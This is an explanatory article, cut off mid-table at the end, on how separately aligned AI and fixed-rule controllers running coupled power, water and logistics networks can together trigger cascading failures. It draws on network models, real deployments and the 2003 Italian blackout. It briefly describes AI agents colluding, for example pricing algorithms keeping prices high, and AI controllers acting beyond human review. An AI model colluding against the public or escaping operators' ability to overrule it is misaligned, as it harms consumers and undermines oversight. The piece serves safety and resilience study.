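# Cascading failure when separately aligned AI controllers share coupled infrastructure

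## What it means for a controller to be safe alone, and how infrastructures depend on each other

Power grids, water systems and logistics networks need one another to work, and in most places different organisations run them. Those organisations leave many minute-to-minute decisions to automatic controllers, some of which now use machine learning. A collapse could spread from one system to another even if every controller involved does what its own operator wants and has passed its own tests.

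A grid controller that has to cut demand quickly might disconnect a district that happens to contain a pumping station supplying cooling water to a power plant. Without the water, the plant has to reduce its output. The power shortage is now worse than before, so the controller disconnects more customers.

The Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona has roughly this layout. Its operator, Arizona Public Service (APS), describes it as the only nuclear plant in the world without access to a surface body of water. It cools itself entirely with recycled wastewater from nearby cities, which flows 28.5 miles downhill by gravity and is then pumped 8 miles, climbing 150 feet (WateReuse, 2015). If the pumps lost power and had no backup, the inflow would stop. The plant would keep running, though, because its reservoirs hold about 12 days of water even in the hottest months, according to the American Nuclear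 Society. Engineers call such a store of water, fuel, energy or stock a buffer, because it keeps a service going after its supply stops. Twelve days gives crews time to restore the pumps before the plant runs out of water, which an hour of storage would not.

Each link in this chain has occurred somewhere, though not all in one sequence. Creamer Media's *Load shedding spells trouble for water supply* (2022) described power cuts in South Africa that stop whole water plants as well as pumps. It added that repairing or replacing a failed pump can take a municipality weeks or months, so a water outage can last much longer than the power cut that caused it. WRI's *40% of India’s Thermal Power Plants Are in Water-Scarce Areas, Threatening Shutdowns* found that 14 of India's 20 largest thermal power utilities shut down at least once between 2013 and 2016 for lack of water. Those shortages came from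 scarce water rather than failed pumps, so they support only the last link.

### Safe in isolation, and separately aligned

A controller is any system that measures part of an infrastructure and changes its settings. It may follow a fixed rule, solve an optimisation problem or run a learned model. It is safe in isolation if it meets its operator's goals and stays within its operator's limits while the rest of the world stays fixed or behaves as it did in testing.

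Every test result is therefore conditional. If W is the range of outside conditions that the tests covered, a pass means that the controller keeps its own part of the infrastructure within limits as long as conditions stay inside W. Other controllers are part of those outside conditions, and they can push conditions out of W, where the test result no longer applies. But a controller can also harm people whom the limits don't protect, even when conditions stay inside W and every limit is met. The grid controller in the chain starts out in this situation, since its operator accepts a disconnected district in exchange for keeping the grid up.

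Controllers are separately aligned when each does what its own operator wants and the operators have no shared objective or joint test. "Aligned" is used here in the narrow sense of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), where an AI system is aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue that this is not enough once several agents interact, because capable agents with very similar objectives can still produce a disaster. Their claim does not include an estimate of how often this would happen.

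Almost all recorded infrastructure failures involve fixed-rule automation or human operators. Their lessons apply to AI controllers only where the failure mechanism does not depend on how the controller works internally.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Sometimes the controllers lack information about each other. The grid controller has a demand figure for the district, but nothing shows it that part of that demand runs a power plant's water supply. If one more database entry would have changed its choice, missing information caused the failure. That information can be hard to supply. Hammond and colleagues point out that even agents with a common goal may be unable to share what they need to, because the information is too complex to transmit or the decision must be made too quickly.

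In other cases the operators want different things. Suppose the grid operator knows about the pumping station but cuts its power anyway, because an outage in the alternative district would cost the company more. The water utility would have chosen differently. More data will not resolve the conflict, though a rule or a payment might. Conflicting goals also make shared information less reliable, because a utility that expects "critical" sites to keep their power has a reason to call all of its sites critical.

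Operators can also share all their information, agree on their goals, and still fail because of physical interactions that nobody modelled. *Vulnerabilities of networked energy infrastructure*, a review of the literature, concludes that highly networked systems can be unstable even when their individual components work as intended. Simple network models, in which a failure spreads from one node to its neighbours, can miss such interactions. In a real grid, the loss of a line raises the load on parallel paths, which may then fail too, as *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) explains. A water utility that studies only its nearest substation can therefore miss important faults. *Resilience assessment and planning in power distribution systems* (2023) reports that failures on distant lines can cause severe water shortages when the power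 system is heavily loaded.

In a heatwave, demand for electricity climbs while rivers run low and warm, and some regions restrict the water that power plants may take. Grid operators may then curtail supply, which disrupts water treatment. Many heat policies still aim at stability within one sector at a time, and PreventionWeb's *The hidden links between heat, water, and energy* warns that measures to protect one system can weaken another. Lewis and Petit argue in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* that, even outside emergencies, managing and regulating each sector separately makes it harder to understand the problems that arise between sectors.

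### Four kinds of interdependency

A dependency runs one way, whereas in an interdependency each of two infrastructures needs the other in order to work. *Interdependency*, an entry in the specialist glossary CIPedia, states that truly mutual dependency seldom occurs. That is fair for single pieces of equipment, since a pumping station needs its substation but not the reverse. It is much less convincing for whole networks, because the water system needs the grid and the grid needs power plants that need water. Different people own the equipment that links the two systems in this loop.

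Indirect links are easy to overlook for the same reason. Lewis and Petit call a household's reliance on electricity a first-order dependency, and its reliance on whatever the electricity system needs a second-order dependency. The household in the opening chain may get its tap water from a different source and still lose its lights when the cooling water stops.

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly set out the standard classification of dependencies between infrastructures in 2001, and Penn State World Campus reproduces their definitions at length. The classification has four kinds, which can overlap.

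- Physical: each infrastructure needs a material output of the other. Their example is a railway and a coal-fired power station, where the railway brings the coal and the station supplies electricity. Pumps and power plants fit here too.
- Cyber: the state of an infrastructure depends on information sent over a communication network. Grid operators run substations through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which need that network to deliver commands, while its routers and cell towers need electricity, as Banerjee, Das and Sen (2017), in *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks*, describe.
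- Geographic: one local event can change the state of several infrastructures because they sit close together. A power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same road bridge do nothing to each other on an ordinary day. If the bridge goes, so do both, along with the road.
- Logical: each affects the other by some route that is not physical, cyber or geographic, usually a human decision. When petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads clog.

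The logical kind matters a good deal for automatic controllers, even though it looks like a leftover category. Rinaldi and colleagues compared it to a control scheme that ties an agent in one infrastructure to an agent in another, wording that the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) repeats in its overview. Lewis and Petit attribute it to the decisions of infrastructure managers. Suppose a water utility installs a controller that runs its pumps when electricity is cheap. The price signal travels over a network, so there is a cyber link. The decision rule adds a logical link by making the pumps respond to the grid's condition and the grid's demand respond to the pumps. This link requires no new pipe or cable, so it would not appear on a map of physical assets.

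### Cascades and common causes

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a fault, a supplier, a model or a signal. Peerenboom, who co-wrote the fourfold scheme, added an intermediate case, the escalating failure, in which a disruption in one infrastructure worsens an independent disruption in another (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

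Power engineers often use "cascade" more narrowly. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* reproduces the definition from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Under that definition, a cascade is an uncontrolled, successive loss of system elements that nobody can keep from spreading beyond an area set by earlier studies. A water pump is not an element of the power system, so a count that follows this definition would leave out the part of the opening chain that matters most here. The broader sense is more useful for failures that spread from one operator to another.

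The two patterns can look alike from a control room, since in both many things stop within a short time, but they need different remedies. A larger reservoir interrupts a cascade from power to water, but it does little if the same faulty software update has stopped both the pumps and the power plant. In that case, operators need equipment that does not share the fault. The Texas outages of 2021 involved both patterns. Cold disabled gas and power equipment at the same time, and power cuts then shut down gas facilities that fed power plants.

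AI adds another possible common cause of failure. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, with shared biases and weaknesses, because few companies can afford to train the largest ones. Two utilities that exchange no power or water could then make the same mistake at the same time. That would be a correlated failure rather than a cascade, although it could easily start one.

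### What keeps a grid running

Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, and its frequency is the number of full cycles per second, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency depends on the balance of supply and demand. When customers draw more power than generators feed in, the generators' spinning mass supplies the difference and slows down, so frequency falls across the whole connected grid.

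Grid frequency initially falls at a rate of roughly f × ΔP / (2H), where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power as a share of the system's rated capacity, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply that full capacity. With f at 50 hertz, H at 4 seconds and 5% of the power suddenly gone, frequency starts to drop by about 0.3 hertz per second. Automatic load shedding in continental Europe begins at 49 hertz, which the grid would reach in about three seconds if nothing else responded, too soon for anyone to phone the water company.

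Load shedding means disconnecting customers to keep the rest of the system running. When frequency drops, automatic devices do it within moments. In a longer shortage, human operators order it, often as cuts that rotate from district to district.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, is local, unlike frequency. It can be fine in one region and dangerous in the next, and equipment tolerates only a band around its intended value. Operators control voltage largely with reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work. Injecting reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so a grid with plenty of generation overall can still have voltage that is too low in some places or, as in the Iberian blackout of 2025, too high.

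A protection relay disconnects a generator, line or transformer when measurements pass a set limit, to protect it from damage. The relay can do this perfectly and still disconnect equipment that the grid badly needs.

### Where the question sits among multi-agent AI risks

The taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues appeared in February 2025 alongside a short summary, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*. It sorts failures among interacting AI agents into three modes based on the agents' objectives, and lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

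Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. Strictly, that means identical preferences over outcomes, which two utilities never have, but Hammond and colleagues extend the term to agents whose goals are close enough, such as two cars that both want to avoid a crash. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left, then had the models choose actions in the same driving scenes. Although each model had learned a workable rule, the specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unspecialised base models. The experimenters deliberately built in the clash and used models that are now old, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often operators' conventions will clash in practice.

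In the taxonomy, a conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different goals where some alternative would have left one of them better off and none worse off, even if there was no hostility between them. If the grid controller could have cut power to an equally large district that had no pumping station, without leaving the grid operator worse off, then cutting the pumps was a conflict. This considers only the two operators, and people in the other district might have been worse off under the alternative. If no such district existed, the cascade still happened, but it was not a conflict.

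Collusion, the third mode, is cooperation that people do not want, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high. It could matter in electricity markets, but it has little to do with the chain of pumps and power plants.

The risk factors fit the infrastructure problem better than the modes do because they do not depend on the agents' objectives. Network effects are the closest match. Small changes in a network's parts or connections can change the behaviour of the whole, and a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. Hammond and colleagues include power blackouts among their non-AI examples. Missing information about other controllers falls under information asymmetries.

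The term "destabilising dynamics" covers systems that respond to one another in loops. The standard example is Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions from experience. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learning agent in a stable environment provably settles on the best policy. When several such agents with partly different goals interact, the same learning rule can make their behaviour cycle. Controllers that never learn can also form loops. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

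The taxonomy has no separate category for a physical link that nobody modelled. Such a link is usually classed under network effects or destabilising dynamics, alongside failures with quite different origins, so the reader has to keep track of whether the agents or the infrastructure were at fault. The evidence was also thin when the taxonomy appeared. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote then that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, and Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents running energy and transport networks as still in the near future.

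## Where AI now acts in power, water and logistics

By late 2026, AI directly controls some parts of the power system, mainly grid batteries, household devices and the reserves that correct imbalances between supply and demand. In grid control rooms it mostly forecasts and advises, and people still decide which lines to switch.

A forecasting tool supplies an estimate, and an advisory tool proposes an action that a person can reject. A tool with direct authority, or controller, carries out the action itself within limits that people set beforehand. A forecasting tool can become part of a controller without any change to the AI. If a utility connects its demand forecast directly to the software that schedules power plants, no one checks the forecast before it affects the plants.

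### Forecasting and advice in power

Utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Uneven results and poor record-keeping limit wider use. One expert quoted by Wilden said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

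Advisory tools are fairly new to control rooms. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes operators who mostly explored solutions by hand and then checked them in a simulator.

The California Independent System Operator (ISO) now has a language-model tool that checks requests to take power plants and lines out of service. The ISO handles these requests as the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, which gives it a wide view of the grid and authority over several operators. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) described the tool as a pilot whose suggestions would remain advisory. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that the tool is now in production and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro works for OATI, which supplies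 the tool.

The ISO's reviewers still make the final decisions. But each day's outages take about 40 hours of staff time to review, and rechecking every result would lose most of the time the tool saves. Reviewers are probably most likely to miss the mistakes that the tool doesn't flag.

The Dutch transmission operator TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions to prevent congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and suggests several remedies, with evidence for and against each. Operators make every decision and carry out every action. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with all eight of the senior operators who used it. Everyone completed the 11 set tasks, though some needed help, and the group's trust score was 69 out of 100. None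 of the tests included a poor recommendation, so they don't show whether operators would catch one.

Britain's system operator, NESO, is designing a dispatch optimiser with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, according to *The Volta programme*. NESO also found partly developed and operational tools for rearranging network connections at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, where they support control-room staff. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding further tools to help operators in real time.

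### Direct action in power

Switzerland's national transmission operator already uses an AI system, the Optimizer Autopilot, to activate control energy. This is the reserve power that makes up the difference when supply or demand departs from the plan. The system predicts the coming imbalance, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval, according to Swissgrid (2026).

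Swissgrid's Autopilot began as an advisory tool. Control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, so Swissgrid brought in interns to help. The company then put the fully automatic version into operation between January and May 2025. Operators regularly check the results, but Swissgrid does not explain how they would stop a particular activation.

Software also makes many of the decisions for grid batteries in Australia. Battery owners submit bids stating how much power they will supply or take at each price, and the market operator uses the bids to dispatch plants every five minutes. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026), auto-bidding now produces the vast majority of revised bids from renewable plants and batteries. The regulator defines auto-bidding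 as an algorithm that follows pre-defined rules with little or no human intervention, so some of it may not use machine learning. The AEMC, which makes the rules for Australia's energy markets, expects these algorithms to use more AI over time.

Vendors say that people set the strategy and software carries it out. Tesla says its Autobidder, which uses machine learning alongside conventional statistics and optimisation, trades continuously within parameters that a human operator sets and adjusts. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) similarly describes a trader changing a setting and an algorithm then submitting the revised bids.

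The Australian Energy Regulator considers it riskier to send automated bids without giving the owner a chance to verify or adjust them, but its bulletin has no legal force. By checking, the owner can catch a bid that breaks the market rules or misstates what the battery can do, but can't see what other owners' software is about to do. Neoen warned in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that the whole market could suffer if enough plants relied on the same outside bidding software without proper separation between clients. Neoen, which owns batteries itself, still opposed requirements for external certification and testing.

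Each home device is tiny, but one company can control a great many of them. Kraken's *No coal for Christmas!* (2025) reported that the company's software controlled more than 5.7 gigawatts of capacity, with 3.2 gigawatts from generators and grid-scale batteries and 2.5 gigawatts from household equipment such as electric cars and heat pumps. According to Kraken, Octopus Energy uses the software to charge customers' cars and to discharge them during the evening peak. EDF uses it to shift the consumption of devices whose owners have opted in, as Moran reported in *EDF customers can unlock energy savings with Kraken* (2025).

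Customers decide whether to take part, and the software handles the timing. The capacity figures come from the vendor, which does not break them down by country, so nobody can tell from them how much power a single grid would gain or lose if the software sent every device the same wrong instruction.

### Water and logistics

Automatic control of water systems is older than the current wave of AI. Bakker and colleagues reported in 2013 that about half of Dutch water supply systems already used predictive flow control, in which software forecasts demand and sets production to match. In trials at five of them, this used slightly less energy than the usual control based on tank levels. The forecast affects the pumps, so this counts as direct action even though the methods are conventional. South Bend, Indiana, has used networked sensors and automatic valves for more than a decade to hold storm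 water in parts of its sewers that still have room.

In logistics, direct control is most visible inside fenced-off sites. Container terminals at Rotterdam's Maasvlakte have used driverless vehicles for years, largely under conventional scheduling software. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' routes. It expected the model to cut their travel time by 10%.

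Aurora began running driverless freight trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although the software still did the driving. In rail, AI is closer to an advisory role. Enlit describes a European project, AI4REALNET, that is developing human-supervised assistants for railways, air traffic and electricity networks.

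Most of these examples date from before 2026, and the warehouse and truck cases rest on company statements. They show that software acts directly in water and logistics, but not how much of it uses AI today or who could overrule it in an emergency. The evidence on who can overrule it is much stronger for power.

### Agents on simulated grids

Researchers have given AI far more authority in simulation than any operator has given it in a control room. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions for agents that control a simulated grid. At each five-minute step an agent could switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations or change generators' output, and its run ended if the grid collapsed.

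The competitions' test grids grew from 14 substations to 118 in later rounds, and one track in 2020 added an opponent that disconnected lines. The best learned agents kept the grid running through many scenarios in which doing nothing led to a blackout. But each agent controlled the whole grid alone, so the competitions did not test what happens when another operator's controller responds.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained policy with a large language model and divides the work among five software agents. One reads the state of the grid and lists voltages outside their limits, overloaded lines and disconnected parts of the network. A planner proposes switching operations, battery use or cuts to customers' demand, in that order of preference. An executor tries the plan on a copy of the grid, and a validator reverses it unless it helps. The fifth agent writes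 an explanation.

The system was tested on three standard networks: the IEEE 30-bus and 69-bus systems and a smaller European medium-voltage network from CIGRE. (A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect.) The hardest case had 29 simultaneous violations. Four of the six language models tested as planner resolved every scenario, while the two smallest resolved 63% and 44%. The fastest model took just under six seconds on average, and the larger ones took more than 16.

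That would be quick enough for many overloads, which can take minutes to damage a line, but not for a sudden loss of generation like the one in the previous section, which left about three seconds before load shedding. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the failure rates are out of date. Zhang and colleagues present their system as exploratory and had not yet compared it with the standard optimisation software that grid operators use.

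Grid-Agent represents customers as power drawn at a bus, which matters more for cascades between sectors. After a plan cuts some of that demand, the validator checks whether the electrical violations have gone. It would therefore accept a plan that cut off a pumping station supplying a power plant, as long as the remaining grid stayed within its limits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model could take critical customers into account, and a grid operator could add them to the planner's instructions, but the validator would still not check what happened to the water supply.

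Power-flow calculations also describe the grid only in its steady state, so they leave out any oscillation on the way there, including one caused by two controllers correcting each other. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed four engineering fields, including power systems, and found a broader mismatch between benchmark tests and operational requirements in all four.

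### What AI needs from the same infrastructure

AI services need electricity and water for their data centres, and telecommunications to carry data in and out. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that AI and infrastructure therefore depend on each other, and proposes measures to make AI in infrastructure more resilient. Large data centres can also strain the grid by disconnecting from it suddenly.

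How much the grid relies on AI in return depends on the authority operators have given it. If California's outage-checking tool goes offline, reviewers work more slowly and the grid keeps running. Losing the Swiss Autopilot would be more serious if staff were out of practice at activating reserves by hand, because they would have to take over while an imbalance was already growing. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in.

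Where the software runs also affects whether operators can use it during a blackout. GridCompanion, an analysis assistant that the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented in April 2026, runs entirely on the grid operator's own computers and does not intervene in the grid, according to VDE (2026). It can keep working when outside communications fail if the control room has backup power. A cloud service powered by a distant grid would keep running through a local blackout, but the operator could lose its connection to the service.

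### How much is known about spread between systems

The broadest recent review of these risks is *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The researchers searched academic databases, conference proceedings, and government and industry reports, mostly from January 2015 to January 2026. They screened 250 records and kept 226 after reading the full texts. Each source had to concern critical infrastructure or a comparable setting, involve AI, and offer evidence on at least one of 50 questions about security risk.

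They describe four routes by which an AI failure could spread between systems:

- A faulty or manipulated forecast leads to bad dispatch decisions, which trigger protection relays and then outages in dependent systems.
- Automated decisions pass a failure along faster than people can respond.
- Several operators rely on the same compromised model or supplier.
- AI-driven protection systems amplify a disturbance, for example because neighbouring ones reinforce each other's reactions.

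Bad forecasts and mutually reinforcing protection systems most closely match the case of separately aligned controllers causing a collapse together. Speed mainly makes the other routes to failure harder to stop, and a shared model is a common cause of failure rather than a cascade.

Only 23 of the review's 226 sources contributed evidence on spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence "comparatively sparse" and attribute this to the difficulty of observing and validating such cascades. Their selection rules may also have contributed, because the review is about security and includes accidental failures only where they overlap with problems such as misuse, compromise or loss of control. Research on well-behaved controllers that interact badly could easily fall outside that scope. The source counts also can't show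 how often such failures happen, since they measure only how much researchers have written.

As of December 2026, investigators do not appear to have traced any documented cross-sector cascade to interacting AI controllers. Thapa and colleagues cite no such event in their discussion of cross-system spread. This is only weakly reassuring, because the AI systems with direct authority over power are recent and mostly control reserves, batteries and home devices. Investigators could also struggle to recognise such a cascade afterwards if most utilities cannot reconstruct what their AI systems did.

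## Failures that pass back and forth between dependent networks

Nobody has yet traced a cross-sector cascade to AI controllers, so the theory rests on simplified network models and on older blackouts that involved people and fixed-rule equipment. The best-known model, from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), contains no controllers. Its nodes work or fail depending on their connections, so researchers can calculate what happens when damage can spread to another network and back.

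### Two networks that need each other

Suppose a power grid, A, and a communication network, B, have the same large number of nodes. Random links join the nodes within each network, independently of the links in the other. Each node in A depends on one specific node in B, and that node depends on it in return. A pair might be a power station and the computer that controls it.

The cascade then runs as follows:

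1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, leaving a share p. Their partners in B fail too.
2. The losses break A into separate clusters. Only the largest one, the giant component, keeps working, and every node outside it fails.
3. The partners of those nodes fail, which breaks B into clusters. Nodes outside B's giant component also fail.
4. Their partners in A fail, and the process repeats until a round removes nothing more.

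Let P_A(y) be the share of A's remaining nodes that belong to its giant component when random losses have left a share y of the network. P_B(x) is the same quantity for B. Because the two link patterns are independent, the nodes that A loses through B's troubles look random from A's side, as if the initial failure had been larger. The cascade therefore stops when

x = p·P_A(y) and y = p·P_B(x).

Here x is the share of B left after the initial failure and the losses caused by A's break-up, and y is the corresponding share of A. The share of nodes still working at the end is x·P_B(x). The equations always have the solution x = y = 0, in which nothing works, so the outcome depends on whether they also have a nonzero solution.

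If both networks are random and have the same average number of links per node, k, the two equations reduce to one:

M = p·(1 − e^(−kM))²

M is the share of all nodes that still work. The term in brackets is the probability that a node has a link to the working part of its network. It is squared because a pair needs such a link in both networks. The equation for a single network is the same without the square.

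That square makes the collapse abrupt. Plotted against M, the left side of the equation is a straight line and the right side is a curve. For a single network, the curve leaves zero with slope pk and bends downwards, so it crosses the line at some positive M as long as pk is greater than 1. The crossing moves smoothly down to zero as p falls to 1/k. With the square, the curve starts out flat, below the line, and climbs later. It crosses the line if p is large but stays below it if p is small. At one value of p in between, the curve just touches the line at an M well above zero. For any smaller p, the only solution is zero.

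Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that two coupled random networks, each averaging k links per node, lose their giant component when the share of nodes surviving the initial failure falls below 2.4554/k. For k = 4, this threshold is 0.614, compared with 0.25 for a single network. A single network can thus lose up to 75% of its nodes before its giant component disappears, while the coupled pair can lose only about 39%. At the threshold, a share 1.2564/k of the nodes still works, or about 31% for k = 4, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves none working.

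With k still at 4, an initial failure of 35% leaves 46% of the nodes working. An initial failure of 40% leaves none working, although it would leave 53% working in a single network. After the 40% failure, the working share falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% over the first four rounds. For the next seven rounds it loses about two percentage points or less per round, which could easily look like recovery. It then drops faster and faster until it reaches zero.

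In their review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) suggest using this slow stage to stop the cascade with few resources. But the model measures time in rounds, and if each round takes a second, an operator has no time to act. The reviewers, several of whom helped develop the theory, also caution that these models show possible mechanisms and do not predict how a particular system will behave.

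### Hubs, partial dependence and distance

In a single network, a few heavily connected nodes, or hubs, protect against random failures, because most failures hit nodes with few links and the hubs keep the rest connected. Some networks in which the number of links per node varies very widely have no collapse threshold, so a giant component survives any random loss short of the whole network.

Coupling turns the broad spread in links per node into a weakness. A hub in the grid may depend on a communication node with a single link, and it fails when that node fails. For a given average, more hubs mean more poorly connected nodes, which are the first to be cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of coupled networks with an average of four links per node and found that the pairs with the broadest spread collapsed after the smallest initial failures. This assumes that nodes in the two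 networks are paired at random. Other research has found that coupled networks generally withstand random failures if hubs depend on hubs.

One-to-one dependence is also unusually strict. Some communication nodes, for example, have emergency power and can work without the grid for a while. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a version in which only some nodes need a partner. The table shows how much difference this makes for random networks with an average of 2.5 links per node. The middle rows use simulations close to the threshold, and the others follow from the formulas above.

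| Nodes that need a partner | Initial loss at which a network breaks up | How it breaks up |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 2% | abruptly |
| 70% in A, 60% in B | about 25% | abruptly |
| 20% in A, 75% in B | about 40% | gradually |
| None | 60% | gradually |

Reducing the dependence between the networks lets the system withstand more damage, and a large enough reduction also makes it decline gradually instead of suddenly.

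The direction of each dependency also matters. Parandehgheibi and Modiano (2013), in *Robustness of Interdependent Networks*, studied a simpler arrangement in which every substation connects directly to a generator and every router to a control centre, so failures can spread only between the networks. In their example with three substations and three routers, a substation could power one router and take its control signals from another. Losing one substation then brought down the other five nodes in turn. When the same links ran both ways, losing that substation brought down nothing else, because every other node still had a working partner.

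The distance between dependent nodes affects how damage spreads. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes two identical square grids in which each node depends on a partner in the other grid, within a set distance. If every partner sits at exactly the same position, the two grids fail identically and failures do not feed back between them. The pair then breaks up after losing about 41% of its nodes, as a single grid would. As the distance grows, the pair tolerates less damage but still breaks up gradually. Beyond a critical distance, a hole can open and spread outwards until everything has failed. If partners can be anywhere in the network, the collapse is still abrupt, but the damage is no longer confined to a growing hole.

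Under some conditions, a hole in the network keeps spreading once it exceeds a certain radius, and that radius does not grow with the size of the network. A threshold set as a percentage of the network would then falsely reassure the operator of a large system, because losing one district could be enough to start a failure that keeps spreading.

Gross and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in a laboratory, using two layers of superconducting material separated by a layer that conducted heat but not electricity. Each layer alone lost its superconductivity gradually as it warmed. When heat could pass between them, both lost it abruptly and at the same time. The experiment confirms that feedback between two physical networks can turn gradual change into sudden change, though infrastructure has operators and backup equipment that the layers lacked.

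### What happened in Italy in 2003

Researchers often illustrate this theory with the blackout of 28 September 2003, which cut off nearly all of Italy except Sardinia. Havlin and colleagues attribute it to coupling between the power and communication networks. In their map, one power station fails, leaving four servers without electricity. Three more servers lose their connection to the rest, the power stations that depend on these servers shut down, and failures continue to pass between the two networks.

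Parandehgheibi and Modiano give a similar account and attribute it to an earlier study by Rosato and colleagues. But the map shows the model's results for the Italian networks, with every server assigned to the nearest power station, rather than what actually failed that night.

The official investigation found a different sequence of events. UCTE, then the association of transmission operators in continental Europe, set up a committee that included experts from countries not involved in the incident. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the following timeline.

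- 03:01: A Swiss line carrying about 86% of its maximum load sagged close to a tree and disconnected. Attempts to reconnect it failed because the voltages at its two ends were too far out of step.
- 03:11: The Swiss coordination centre phoned the Italian operator and asked it to reduce imports by 300 megawatts (MW). Italy did so within ten minutes, but this was not enough.
- 03:25: A second Swiss line, which had been running at about 110% of its rated capacity, also touched off a discharge to a tree. It could safely carry that overload for only about 15 minutes, which the operators did not know. The remaining connections to Italy disconnected within about 12 seconds.
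- 03:28: Frequency in Italy fell to 47.5 hertz, and nearly all the power stations still running disconnected.

This sequence includes no communication failure. The Italian control room first lost data from parts of the country at 06:31, three hours after the blackout, when a telecommunications network became unavailable. The Italian energy regulator found in its *Resoconto dell'attività conoscitiva in ordine alla interruzione del servizio elettrico* (Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas, 2004) that remote control was unusable from 08:00 to 14:40 because the telecommunications systems had inadequate backup power.

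The two investigations disagree about how much this slowed restoration. UCTE thought the loss of data that began at 06:31 had little effect on restoration time, though it said later outages complicated the work. The regulator concluded that the loss of remote control slowed the recovery because crews had to switch equipment by hand. The dependence between power and communications may have prolonged the blackout, but it did not cause the blackout to spread.

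The collapse after the separation came mainly from within the power system. Italy had lost imports equal to about 24% of its demand. Automatic devices disconnected about 10,900 MW of pumps and customers, well above the initial shortage of about 6,600 MW, but power stations supplying about 7,500 MW also disconnected. The regulator found that 21 generating units had apparently disconnected earlier than the connection rules allowed, and that load shedding had fallen short of the required level. In May 1993, most of the Italian grid had also lost its connection to Europe, with a shortage of 4,100 MW, but it stabilised at about 48.8 hertz and did not collapse.

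The minutes before the separation are more instructive for separately aligned controllers. European operators followed a rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single element. UCTE concluded that the Swiss grid met this rule only if operators could count on help from outside Switzerland, above all the shutdown of pumps in Italy that were using about 3,500 MW. No formal agreement covered that help, and operators asked for less than a tenth of it in the phone call.

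The Italian energy regulator, Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas (AEEG), therefore found that the Swiss companies had broken the rule. Its evidence from Switzerland was incomplete because the Swiss energy office gave no information to the joint inquiry it ran with the French regulator, CRE (AEEG and CRE, 2004).

Italy's grid also met the rule before the first line failed. Its operator assumed neighbouring grids were secure enough not to cut Italy off. Each side had judged itself safe based on an assumption about the other. People and fixed-rule devices made these decisions, but an AI controller tested against a well-behaved neighbour would rely on the same kind of assumption.

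### Why power failures jump

The strict network model also leaves out how power shifts onto the remaining parallel lines after a failure, in amounts determined by physics.

Suppose power stations send 1,000 MW to a city over three lines. The northern and coastal lines each have half the impedance of the southern line, so each carries twice as much power.

| Line | Limit | Normal flow | After the northern line fails | After the coastal line fails too |
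|---|---|---|---|---|
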